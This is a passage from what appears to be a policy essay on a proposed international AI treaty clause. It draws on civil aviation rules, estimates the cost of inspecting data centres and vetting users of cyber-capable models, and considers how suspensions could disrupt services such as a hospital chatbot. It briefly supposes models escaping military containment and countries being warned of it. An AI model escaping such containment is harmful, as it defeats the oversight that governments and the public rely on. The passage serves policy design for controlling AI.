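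Civil aviation suggests a partial solution. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends the UN's aviation agency as a model for AI because its rules have kept pace with aircraft already in daily use. The agency's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, excludes military aircraft but requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate military ones. An AI treaty could likewise require armed forces to contain the models they test and warn other countries when one escapes. It would do little about deliberate attacks, but a government that had caused an accident might well want to disclose it quickly.

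### What the clause would cost

Inspection would take a fair number of specialists, though other treaties manage comparable work. According to Uppsala University (2026), about 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. If 20 developers each used five large data centres, monthly visits to all of them would total 1,200 a year, or two-fifths of the nuclear agency's total. It would be harder to find inspectors who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

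Vetting would cost more. If 300,000 organisations and people needed the best cyber tools, in line with Anthropic's estimate, and each check took two hours, the work would occupy 375 people for a year. The companies that host the models would do most of it, and the burden would be greatest for small security firms, which would have to prove who they were to each host.

The clause could also interrupt ordinary services, as the export order on Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames that episode on the lack of a standard review process and of proportionate remedies, and proposes a statutory review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. Under paragraph 3 the Inspectorate can suspend only a controlled activity, so the hospital should keep its chatbot while the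 developer repairs a faulty test environment. But if the fault were in the filter that keeps listed abilities from the public, suspending the activity in paragraph 2(c) would switch off the chatbot as well.
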